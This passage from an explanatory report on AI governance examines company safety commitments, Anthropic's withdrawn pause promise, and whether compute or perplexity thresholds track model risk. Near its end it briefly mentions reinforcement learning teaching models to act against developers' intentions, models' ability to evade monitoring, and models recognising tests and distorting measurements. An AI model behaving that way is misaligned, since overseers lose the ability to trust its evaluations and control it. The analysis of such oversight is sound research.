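Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies out of 30 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73% and Apple 13%. The average is 52% in the abstract on the publisher's page, 53% in an earlier version of the paper and 54% in the published paper. The sixteen scores in the published paper's results section average 52.5%.

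| White House commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models by attacking them ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 50% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

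Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights. In Wang and colleagues' paper, the average for that commitment is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results section. Palantir's score seems to explain the gap. Palantir gets all three security points by default in the earlier version's detailed score sheet, because it does not develop frontier models, but gets zero in the summary table. The average is 16.7% without those three points and 22.9% with them.

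Default points also explain much of the 92% score for marking AI-made content. Half the companies had no flagship model that produced audio or images, and most of them received full marks for a promise that did not apply. Without those four indicators, Anthropic's overall score would fall only from 80% to 77%, but Palantir's would fall from 37% to 27%. It would be better to leave out promises that do not apply than to count them as kept.

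The ranking depends on the weights as well. Google beats Microsoft when every indicator counts equally, but Microsoft leads by 74% to 72% when every commitment does. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large for such choices to reverse, but a gap of one or two points between companies ranked next to each other means little.

### What a compliance score cannot show

A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did not publish what it did. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. If ten of the sixteen companies ran an insider threat programme and only one mentioned it, the indicator would average 6% when 63% of the companies had a programme. This problem is probably worst for weight security, where companies have good reasons to keep their measures secret.

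Companies can also overstate their compliance. Meta said it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce took credit for paying outsiders who find security flaws, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. The scorers gave no credit for either claim, but they had no way to inspect the companies, so they could have missed a false statement that was better worded.

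Vague promises are easy to keep. The companies promised to work on "protecting children", and Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for partnering with two child-protection organisations, even though they note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They were much stricter about the promise to help citizens understand AI's "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact". OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI no point because the fund's description mentioned only capabilities. Both decisions are defensible, but a point for one promise does not represent the same effort as a point for the other.

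Companies may have been doing some of what they promised before they signed. The team's automated search covered each company's conduct since the beginning of 2023, about six months before anyone signed. All sixteen companies earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they would do anyway to attract customers. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case the high scores show which companies found the commitments easy to make.

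### Scores for the Seoul promises

The sixteen companies that promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit also promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. That month a watchdog group, The Midas Project, reported that most of the sixteen, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise, according to its press release in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. This all-or-nothing test is harsher than averaging, because a company that keeps nine parts of a promise out of ten fails it but would score 90% on an average.

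Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with a published policy, and the number was still twelve in December 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would score 54% overall.

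These figures are much lower than the White House scores because they measure the strength of a company's promises, not whether it keeps them. A company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still score 8%. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

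California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. An official would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to act "as appropriate". The law could encourage vaguer frameworks, since a precise promise is easier to break. Researchers could test this by scoring how specific each framework was before and after SB 53 took effect.

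### How the chemical industry's promise was tested

Studies of AI commitments have not compared companies that made a promise with similar companies that made none. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) made that comparison for the American chemical industry. In 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its codes, which contained over 100 management practices. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

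Many chemical firms did not belong to the association, and the law made members and non-members alike report their toxic emissions from 1987, before the programme began. King and Lenox used reports from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, covering 1987 to 1996. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The analysis worked as follows:

- They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol.
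- They calculated what a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would be expected to emit each year, and measured how far each facility was above or below that figure.
- They averaged these gaps for each firm and compared how fast members and non-members improved, allowing for differences such as size and how well known the firm was.

Members improved more slowly than non-members, with a difference of −0.045 on the study's standardised scale (95% confidence interval about −0.072 to −0.018). A stricter analysis compared each firm with itself, so only firms that joined or left during the period could reveal an effect. It gave a difference of −0.070 (95% confidence interval about −0.148 to 0.008). Because this interval includes zero, King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but the interval also excludes all but a very small benefit.

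The study also compared the periods before and after Responsible Care's launch. Members and non-members had been improving at similar rates until 1990. Non-members' annual rate of improvement then rose by 10.8 percentage points, while members' rose by only 1.7. Over the whole period the industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a study of members alone might have credited Responsible Care with a large success.

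The comparison has weaknesses. Firms with higher emissions for their size and sector were more likely to join, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully. The programme may also have led non-members to cut emissions, because members advised their suppliers and customers or because campaigners turned their attention to firms outside the association. In that case the comparison would understate the programme's benefit to the whole industry.

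King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties and informed outsiders. They contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's association, which twice gave its own safety assessments to the government regulator, leading the regulator to order a shutdown in one case. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later named outside pressure and impartial checks among the features of effective programmes, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

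### What an AI version would need

A comparable study of AI companies would need an outcome that every developer has to report in the same way, whether or not it signed a commitment. The reports would have to begin before the commitment, as the emissions data did. No such data exist for AI in 2023, when companies made the White House commitments. The study would also need many companies that signed and many that didn't, and preferably some that signed years after others.

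The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because nearly all the leading Western developers have signed. The Seoul signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was not among the original sixteen, but it differs from OpenAI in its customers, its access to chips and the laws it is subject to, so its conduct is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done without signing.

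There are also too few companies to estimate the effect of signing reliably. Suppose that 8 of 16 signatories run an insider threat programme, compared with 1 of 4 similar non-signatories. The difference is 25 percentage points, but its standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/16 + 0.25 × 0.75/4), also 25 points, so the 95% interval runs from −24 to +74. With these data, signing could have greatly improved security or made it worse.

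Comparing practices may be more feasible than comparing companies. Researchers could list safety practices that experts recommended in early 2023, separate those in the White House commitments from those left out, and score both groups in June 2023 and December 2024. If the promised practices rose from 40% to 53% and the others from 30% to 41%, the promise would account for at most a small part of the improvement. The comparison would still be misleading if companies had promised only what they already planned to do, or if one promise had led them to adopt other practices. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they changed their conduct.

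For now, the main evidence that voluntary commitments change companies' conduct comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic (2026) states that its Responsible Scaling Policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons. It also says the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within a few months. The claim about filters is specific enough that internal records could support or refute it. The claim about rivals is weaker, because governments were pressing all three companies to manage the same risks at the time.

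### When keeping the promise becomes costly

Anthropic's policy is also the best-known example of a voluntary commitment that has come under pressure. The first version, published in September 2023, tied each level of model capability to a set of safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

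Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- It could not always tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and politicians had come to favour competitiveness and growth.
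- A single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It replaces some hard commitments with public goals the company will grade itself on. It also requires a report on risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

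Critics replied that a promise is worth little if a company can withdraw it when it starts to matter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments deserve trust.

Anthropic and its critics are partly answering different questions. Anthropic's argument about competitors is a reason to think a unilateral pause would be unwise, but it does not show that the promise was binding. If anything, it supports the critics on that point, because competition is the kind of pressure a binding promise would have had to withstand. On the other hand, Anthropic says it met the safeguards it needed in May 2025 at reasonable cost. By its own account, then, it withdrew the promise to pause before it had to keep or break it.

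Compliance scoring can miss a withdrawn promise. A researcher who scores a company against its current policy will find no breach of a promise the company has deleted, so a weaker policy can produce a higher score. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification. Anthropic says its policy went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, and it publishes marked-up comparisons for most of them. Researchers should score companies against the original promise and record each withdrawal separately.

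One withdrawn promise is enough to refute the claim that companies always stand by their promises under pressure, but it doesn't show how often they do. News coverage can't establish the rate either, because kept promises rarely make headlines. A fair test would begin with a list of promises and a rule for identifying occasions when keeping them would put a company at a disadvantage, such as a rival's release during safety testing. Suppose researchers found 40 such occasions, and companies kept the promise on 30, withdrew it before acting against it on 6, and broke it on 4. The success rate would be 90% if only breaches counted as failures, and 75% if withdrawals did too. To find these occasions, researchers would need internal records of delayed releases and rejected shortcuts, which companies seldom publish.

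## Do training compute thresholds track risk?

Laws in Europe, California and New York use training compute to pick out the AI models that need extra scrutiny, with the line at 10^25 FLOP in Europe and 10^26 in the two states. The proxy claim behind them is that models above such a line are riskier than models below it. It depends on three smaller claims:

- Compute tracks capability, so a model trained with more compute can generally do more. This is testable wherever developers disclose their compute or outsiders can estimate it.
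- Capability tracks harm. This is partly testable. Researchers can measure whether a model can break into a computer system, but they can't observe how often criminals will use it for that, and the most severe harms have never happened.
- The line is in the right place. Data can show which models fall on each side of 10^25 FLOP. How many harmless models officials should inspect in order to catch one dangerous model is a value judgement.

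### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds only as an initial filter. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. Under their proposal, a developer whose model crosses the threshold should notify the government and test the model, and the test results should then determine which safeguards it needs.

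Heim and Koessler list mostly practical advantages of compute thresholds. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. Thresholds also exempt companies that can't afford large training runs. Heim and Koessler argue that the measure is hard to cheat because, with a given design and training method, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model. They accept that capability tests track risk better, but nobody can run those tests before the model exists.

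Compute was also useful for forecasting. Researchers had found "scaling laws", formulas that relate a model's training compute to how well it predicts text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could track who was buying chips and energy, then use these laws to predict roughly how large an advance a new model would be.

If a compute threshold is only a filter, the fair test is how many dangerous models it misses, because those models may get no official attention. When a harmless model falls above the threshold, its developer only has to do some paperwork and testing.

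In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) expects thresholds to miss many risky models. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. She cites Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and easily outperforms the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Better data, better training methods and letting a model calculate for longer when it answers can all substitute for training compute. Hooker also points out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number.

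Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of a filter, but they agree with her that more efficient training weakens any fixed threshold over time. They expect this to happen gradually, while she thinks it is already happening too fast for a fixed number to work. People can measure the rate in dispute.

The answer depends on how capability is measured. The machine-learning researcher Rylan Schaeffer and his colleagues compared models' training compute with their results on multiple-choice exams. Scores correlated strongly with compute when they were based on the log of the probability a model gave to the right answer, but the correlation was weaker on every exam they tried when they used the share of questions it got right. This is because getting a question right also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. A model trained with more compute may give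 the right answer a probability of 35% instead of 20% and still get the question wrong, because it gives 40% to another option. Anyone testing a compute threshold should therefore choose the measure of capability before looking at the results.

### Treating the threshold as a screening test

Doctors evaluate a quick screening test by comparing it with a slower, more reliable diagnosis. Researchers can evaluate a compute threshold in the same way, by comparing it with the results of thorough testing of each model. Each model then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is above or below the threshold and whether testing finds it dangerous.

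| | Above the line | Below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | Caught | Missed |
| Harmless model | False alarm | Correctly left alone |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the threshold catches, or caught/(caught + missed). Specificity is the share of harmless models that it leaves alone. Lowering the threshold never reduces sensitivity and never increases specificity. A threshold of zero catches every dangerous model, but every harmless model becomes a false alarm.

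Six well-known models can serve as a small worked example. Their compute figures come from the research group Epoch AI. Their capability scores come from an internal Anthropic index that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published in December 2026, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026).

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
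|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 130 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 137 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 140 |
| o1 | About 4 × 10^25 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Between 10^25 and 10^26 | 149 |

Epoch AI's list has no exact figures for o1 and o3. The o1 entry uses Epoch AI's best guess that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute. The upper limit for o3 comes from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which includes o3 among models that used less than three times more compute than GPT-4.

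Suppose, for illustration, that any model scoring 140 or more is dangerous. Nobody has shown that danger begins at 140 or at any other score.

| | Above 10^25 | Below 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 140 or more | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Score under 140 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Neither threshold separates the three stronger models from the three weaker ones. A threshold of 10^25 flags all six models, giving a sensitivity of 3/3 and a specificity of 0/3, while a threshold of 10^26 flags none, giving a sensitivity of 0/3 and a specificity of 3/3.

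The figure for GPT-4.5 could also be too low. In its notes on another model, Epoch AI groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3, which it estimates at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 exceeded 10^26 FLOP, the higher threshold would cover only GPT-4.5, which scored lower than all three models below the threshold.

Six models are too few to establish much. When a threshold catches none of three dangerous models, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity still runs from 0 to 71%. The sample also favours the critics, because Kaplan cited these models to show that capability can rise without better pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The compute estimates could bias the result the other way. Developers disclosed no compute for several of these models, including GPT-4o, so Epoch AI inferred it from their benchmark scores. Using those estimates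 to test whether compute tracks benchmark scores is partly circular and may make the relationship look stronger than it is.

None of the six models is below 10^25, so they can't show what the European threshold misses. Epoch AI's check of its own method helps with that. Epoch took open models with known compute, hid the compute of one model or a whole family at a time, and estimated it from benchmark scores. The estimate works as a capability score because it is the compute a typical model would need to do equally well.

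| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Compute implied by its scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^25 |

Three of these models performed like a typical model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European threshold catches only one of them, Llama 3 405B, so its sensitivity is 1/3. It raises no false alarms, so its specificity is 3/3. A threshold of 10^26 would miss all three. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 would have sorted all six models correctly, since each of the three stronger models used more compute than any of the weaker ones. The European threshold was therefore too high for these open models, but compute itself tracked their capability well,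 unlike among the six models that Kaplan scored, where it was a poor guide.

The most likely reason is reasoning training, in which a model solves problems step by step and is rewarded for right answers. o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had this training, but none of the open models did.

A government could run a much better test, but only if it also examined models below its compute threshold. An official who tests only the models above the threshold will never find the dangerous ones below it. Medical researchers call this mistake verification bias. Suppose 30 models are above the threshold and 300 are below it. The official tests the 30, finds 12 dangerous ones, and reports that the threshold works. If 6 of the other 300 are also dangerous, the threshold identified only 12 of the 18 dangerous models, a sensitivity of 67%. A random sample of 50 of those 300 would contain none of the 6 about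 a third of the time, so the sample would need to be fairly large.

The testers should also give every model the same tools and thinking time, and fix the score that counts as dangerous before they see any results. Repeating the exercise every year would show whether sensitivity was falling.

### How fast the relationship is changing

The largest data set on this question is in *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), which collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six benchmarks and averaged them for each model. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Puri warns that some developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which would exaggerate the trend.

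Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. For most language models, it is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with a tenth of the parameters needs the same compute if it is trained on ten times as much text, and developers do train small models on very large amounts of text. Puri's result therefore shows that capable models are becoming much easier to run, but the compute needed to train them has probably fallen by less than a factor of ten.

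GPT-5 is more direct evidence. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, although it was the better model on many useful tasks, including coding. Each earlier model in the series had used more than the one before. Epoch AI attributes the change to reasoning training, which it estimates can cut the pretraining needed for a given performance by about ten times. It illustrates the saving with rough costs:

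- The older approach spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training, or $202 million in total.
- With reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of later training needs only $20 million of pretraining, or $22 million in total.

Epoch AI thought this drop in compute would be temporary and that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5, because the compute used for later training was growing too fast to stay small. If so, compute may become a better guide again, provided officials also count later training.

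Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. This was reasonable in 2024, since fine-tuning typically added about 1% to a model's compute, and at most about 14% in the large models that they knew of. But Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. A small amount of reasoning training, combined with longer thinking time, had already raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1. Epoch AI argues that spending the same extra compute on pretraining would have made almost no difference.

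Other methods add capability that a FLOP count can miss. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Rules usually count the student's training but not the teacher's. Developers also train models on text written by other models. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to produce this text, but President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, did not.

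Longer thinking time and tools such as a web browser or a coding environment make a model more capable after training. Epoch AI shows that o3 performs much better with tools than without them, at the same training compute. A training compute threshold cannot account for these gains, regardless of where it is set.

This evidence supports Hooker's view on the speed of change. Compute could still work as a filter, because the most capable models may still come from the developers with the largest training runs, as Epoch AI expects. But the evidence weakens the argument that compute thresholds are hard to evade. That argument holds for a fixed training method, and developers now have several ways to cut compute while keeping most of the capability.

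### From capability to harm

The link between capability and harm is harder to test, partly because a model's risk can change while its training compute stays the same. Suppose a developer replaces material about cyberattacks in a model's training data with the same amount of other text. The model's score on a hacking test falls from 90% to 80%, so it is less useful to criminals, but its FLOP count is unchanged. The effect might still be modest. If the developer's previous model scored 30%, filtering would have removed only a sixth of what would have been a 60-point gain.

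A general capability score might also miss a change like this, because it averages over many skills. Researchers validating a threshold against cyberattack risk should use a hacking test as the diagnosis, and those concerned with biological weapons need a different test. The same threshold could have high sensitivity for hacking and low sensitivity for biology.

Many harms can be done with models of very limited capability. Puri simulated disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfake campaigns, based on real cases, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. He found that ten older data-centre chips, costing a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, would be enough to run any of these campaigns. Lowering a compute limit to stop them would not help, because the ordinary business and research tasks he measured, such as transcribing customer calls, needed more compute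 than the campaigns.

Puri's simulation shows that criminals could afford the attacks, but he acknowledges that no one has fully proved that models of this size can carry them out. He also measured the compute needed to run models, while the laws count the compute needed to train them. Supporters of thresholds can fairly reply that other laws deal with fraud, and that compute thresholds are meant for much larger disasters. In that case, their claim should specify large-scale disasters, because "Models above 10^25 FLOP are riskier" may be true of attacks on a power grid even though it is false of voice-cloning scams.

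Higher capability can also increase harm indirectly. Heim and Koessler point out that people use better models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so a failure does more damage. Researchers could test this by comparing how many users models have. But one skilled attacker could cause a catastrophe even if a model has few users, so user counts cover only part of the risk.

### Where to draw the line, and how many models it catches

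Choosing a compute threshold requires a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, as well as estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would catch two more dangerous models and add 50 harmless ones. The lower threshold is better if missing one dangerous model is worse than 25 needless inspections. Tests can provide the counts of dangerous and harmless models, but whether a miss is that much worse depends partly on the actual consequences of each error and partly on how much risk a society will accept.

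The number of models above each threshold also matters, because regulators have limited staff. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts this number by projecting investment and chip prices. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts it by projecting the total compute available and dividing it among models of different sizes.

| Date | Source | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
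|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (count) | Kumar and Manning | About 30 | 2 |
| Start of 2027 | Epoch AI | Not forecast | About 30 (range 10 to 80) |
| End of 2028 | Kumar and Manning | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 2030 | Epoch AI | Not forecast | 235 (61 to 528) |

The forecasts are compatible. If Epoch AI's central figure grows steadily from 30 to 235, it will reach about 118 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. But both teams extrapolated from the same database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data.

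Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP contains 33 models through mid-2025. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26. These numbers match the starting point of the forecasts, but they are too early to test them. The projection for the start of 2027 can soon be tested, and a count below 10 or above 80 would be evidence against it.

Even an up-to-date count would be uncertain. Epoch AI labels 10 of its 33 entries "speculative" and gives no compute figure for eight of them. It could not rule out that another 22 models were above 10^25, so the true number in mid-2025 might have been as high as 55. Its estimates of compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders can't check these forecasts properly unless developers report their compute.

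If the forecasts are roughly right, a fixed threshold will soon cover far more models than officials inspect today. Heim and Koessler give reasons to move it in either direction. More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, because dangerous models will need less compute. But evidence that the models just above it are harmless would be a reason to raise it, and so would the growing burden on smaller developers.

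A threshold that moves automatically would keep the number of covered models stable. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year. Hooker proposes a similar threshold, set at a percentile of the models released that year, along with an index that combines several measures of risk. But under a relative threshold, a model can drop out of scope without becoming any safer. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help someone attack a hospital today, it will still be able to when the largest run reaches 10^28 FLOP, but Kumar and Manning's rule would no longer cover it.

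### Perplexity as a replacement

OpenAI proposed a different measure on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model text that it has not seen in training and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is

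L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

for a text of N tokens, and perplexity is e^L. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, L would be about 0.69 and the perplexity 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower is better.

Perplexity is a more direct measure of capability than training compute. Better data or a more efficient training method lowers perplexity even when compute stays the same, so a perplexity threshold would catch some of the improvements that make compute thresholds go out of date.

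Pachocki wants developers to promise not to pass common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He expects major new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He does not say where the first limit should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later also called for agreed limits (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

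OpenAI also published the log-perplexity of its own models, which has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, it would fall from 0.80 to 0.70 in about eight months, so a limit in that range could soon matter.

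In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved enormously in the almost three years between them. He concludes that nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. Anyone using perplexity to track OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2025 would have missed that progress.

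Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's loss figures, but argues that loss has three drawbacks as a basis for limits. The most serious is that it doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between 0.902 and 0.904, but their capability scores rise from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, and a score of only 137. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

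His other two objections concern how developers would react. They could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as capable, with almost no downside. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Citing Anthropic's reply, Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could use a pause to find better training methods.

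Comparing companies' models is also difficult because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would wrongly appear closer to a limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this. The companies would also need to test their models on the same text, and OpenAI measured its models on its own computer code.

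The two companies disagree less than these objections suggest. Pachocki proposed using perplexity with other measurements, and Kaplan would keep it as one of several. Neither has published a test of how many dangerous models a loss limit would miss.

### When a measure becomes a target

Hooker and Kaplan both worry about Goodhart's law, which Hooker quotes in its familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

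Training compute tracked capability because developers who wanted a stronger model usually bought more compute. Once crossing a compute threshold brings legal duties, some developers have a reason to strengthen their models in other ways. Suppose ten developers each want a model with a certain dangerous capability, and before any law they all use more than 10^26 FLOP to get it. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would catch all ten models, a sensitivity of 100%. After a law sets that threshold, four of the developers reach the same capability with 9 × 10^25 FLOP by using distillation and reasoning training. Sensitivity falls to 60%, although nobody has lied about their compute or broken the law.

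Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's lower training compute to the better returns from reasoning training and OpenAI's hurry to compete. In this case, the relationship between compute and capability changed without any developer trying to avoid a threshold. Moving the threshold can correct for a general change in technology, but developers who are trying to avoid it will adjust to the new one as well.

Researchers could look for avoidance by checking whether an unusual number of models fall just below a compute threshold after a law takes effect. Public estimates are too rough for this because they can be off by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could appear anywhere from about 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Developers' own records would be precise enough, and regulators could require them from companies on both sides of the threshold.

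A developer who reduces compute must find another source of capability, which takes effort and skill. If Kaplan is right, a developer can make the loss look worse with hardly any effort. Perplexity may therefore track capability more closely than compute does, but only until a limit is based on it, after which it may track capability less closely. Kaplan proposes tracking three more things alongside loss: the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A developer would find it harder to keep all four below a limit while building a more dangerous model, although models that recognise when they are being tested might distort some of these measures too.

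## What can be tested by random assignment

Assigning a measure at random removes confounding. In the earlier example, a useless safety pledge seemed to cut incidents by almost half because most of its signers were large companies. If a lottery had picked which 100 of the 200 companies took the pledge, each group would have contained about 50 large and 50 small companies. The expected number of incidents in each group would then have been 20, with 5 at large companies and 15 at small ones, so the false difference would have disappeared.

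The lottery also balances features that nobody has measured, such as how careful the managers are, because the draw does not depend on them. In the notation used earlier, a company's Y1 and Y0 are unrelated to its assigned group, so the difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the average of Y1 − Y0.

The balance is only approximate. In about 95% of draws, the pledge group would contain between 43 and 57 large companies. Confidence intervals account for this chance variation, and researchers can reduce it by holding separate lotteries for large and small companies.

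### Which measures a lottery can assign

A trial is possible only if someone can give the measure to some people or firms and withhold it from others. Several parts of AI governance meet this condition.

| Measure | What the lottery assigns | Outcome | Main threat to the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and warnings | Users or posts | Belief and sharing | People pay more attention in a survey than on their phones |
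| Human review of AI decisions | Cases or reviewers | Share of AI errors caught | Reviewers try harder when they know it is a test |
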